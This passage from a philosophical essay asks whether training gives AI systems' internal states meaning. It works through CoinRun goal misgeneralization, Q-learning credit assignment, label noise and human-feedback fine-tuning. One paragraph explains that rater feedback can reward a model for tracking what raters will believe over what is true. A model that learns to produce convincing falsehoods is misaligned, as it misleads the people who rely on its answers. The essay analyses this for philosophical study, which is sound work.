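More varied lessons can produce better agents, for the same reason that the child in the bird lessons needed squirrels and bats. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents were far less likely to ignore a moved coin in the test. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and reproduced the original failure when the coin was always at the end during training. When they placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level instead, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

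This doesn't remove the difficulty about untested cases. The agent trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of levels never met one near the start during training, but it responded correctly when it later did. Dretske would want its state's content to include such coins, just as he wanted the concept of a pupil who had learned "water" from XYZ to include H2O. They are included because they would have caused the state during training. By the same rule, the content of the first agent's state G includes ends of levels that have no coin. The first agent is then always right about ends, and the second is always right about coins. The second agent's training was clearly better, but on Dretske's account we can say only that the two agents learned different things, not that the first learned the wrong thing.

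We say that the first agent went wrong because it missed the reward. If rewards can set a standard that the agent's states fail to meet, that standard may not depend on training coming to an end.

### Can a number do the teacher's work?

Fodor considered a similar reply about human lessons and objected that it relied on the teacher's intention to reward only the right answers. In machine learning, a program makes the corrections using a number called the loss. For a language model in pretraining, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the loss from about 1.39 to about 0.69. The program adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, and this procedure is defined without reference to meaning, truth or anyone's intentions.

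Rewards work differently, because they don't specify the correct answer. Butlin explains one method, Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in situation s. After each action it shifts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and touching the coin brings a reward of 10. For the move that reaches the coin, the formula gives 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. Once the estimate for that move has risen to 10, the formula for the move before it gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, although that move brought no reward itself. In this way credit spreads back along the route. (Langosco and colleagues used another method, in which the critic's estimates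 play a similar part.)

Butlin argues that training can set a standard of success. He applies Shea's view of learned functions to networks, since training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects. On this view, AlexNet has the function of classifying images, so it can misclassify one. But it has no goals, because its answers don't affect its later inputs, and training compares each answer only with the label for that image. Systems that learn from rewards do have goals, since their training takes account of how one action makes later rewards possible.

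This gives a more natural result for the CoinRun agents. In training, heading right earned reward only because the coin was there, and reaching an end wall without a coin would have earned nothing. If G's content depends on what explained the agent's success, G means something like "the coin is that way", and it is false when the agent has already run past a coin in the middle of the level.

Someone had to decide that the coin would bring the reward, but this doesn't violate the naturalistic condition, which forbids semantic words in the explanation of content and not minds in the history of the thing explained. We can say that the program added 10 whenever the character touched the coin without mentioning intentions, and the agents would have learned the same way if the same program had come about by accident. An objection based on the designers' intentions has more force against the claim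 that training confers functions at all. Butlin observes that every real form of learning comes either from natural selection or from design by intelligent agents, and he takes this as a reason for confidence that learning sets standards. But if a series of adjustments counts as learning only because somebody designed it to improve something, the designer's purposes are part of the explanation after all.

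### Feedback that depends on human judgement

Labels are harder to defend than the coin. To AlexNet, the label on a picture is only a category number that a person assigned. Suppose that 1 in every 100 pictures labelled "panda" shows a badger. The network with the lowest loss on the training set reproduces these labels too. We can call these labels wrong only because we know what the labeller meant by "panda", and the same problem arose with the human teacher whom the cat also fooled. A theorist who uses the labels alone has to say that P means "panda or badger that a labeller took for one".

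The dispute about language models depends on the same point. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback can give a model a function that concerns the world. The people who rank answers judge them partly on truth, which depends on the facts. So on this view a fine-tuned model has the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. They add that the model's dependence on people need not matter. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet our thoughts are about it because we learned of it from others who had contact with it. They suggest that a language model is connected to the world through other people in the same way.

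Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the comparison with natural learning and selection. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so contact with the world corrected such mistakes in its ancestors. A language model faces only human raters, who judge its words, and Cojocariu argues that it borrows its connection with the world from them. His argument is part of a larger view that only an organism's own encounters can connect a mind with the world, and that the most basic connection needs no representations. One can doubt that view and still accept his point about raters.

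Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one that is false but plausible. They prefer the true answer in 90 pairs and the false one in the other 10. A state that tracks truth would earn the higher reward 90 times, but a state that tracks what the raters will believe would earn it 100 times, so training favours the second. In the earlier example, a pebble never fed the chick, however much it looked like a seed, but a false answer that convinces the raters earns as much reward as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters mostly prefer true answers because they are true, so truth still explains much of the training's success. That seems fair, but the explanation now relies on the raters' knowledge, and therefore on beliefs that already have content.

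The comparison with uranium has the same limit. It may well explain how a language model's states can be about things the model has never encountered, given that people's thoughts are about them. But Dretske asked how anything comes to be about anything in the first place, and testimony can't explain that.

Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively offer a more promising case in their 2026 post. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position on the board, because this helps it predict the next move. They report that models trained on board games do encode positions, in ways that affect their outputs. Nobody has to judge whether such a state is correct, because a model that gets the position wrong will tend to predict illegal moves, and its loss will rise. This is closer to the chick and its seeds than to a rater choosing the better answer.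 The CoinRun reward is closer still, because it depends only on whether the character touches the coin.

When feedback is independent of human judgement in this way, mistakes can occur during training as well as after it. For the agents trained with some randomly placed coins, a state that sent the character past a coin to the end of the level brought no reward. On an account like Shea's, that state could be false even before the engineers fixed the weights.
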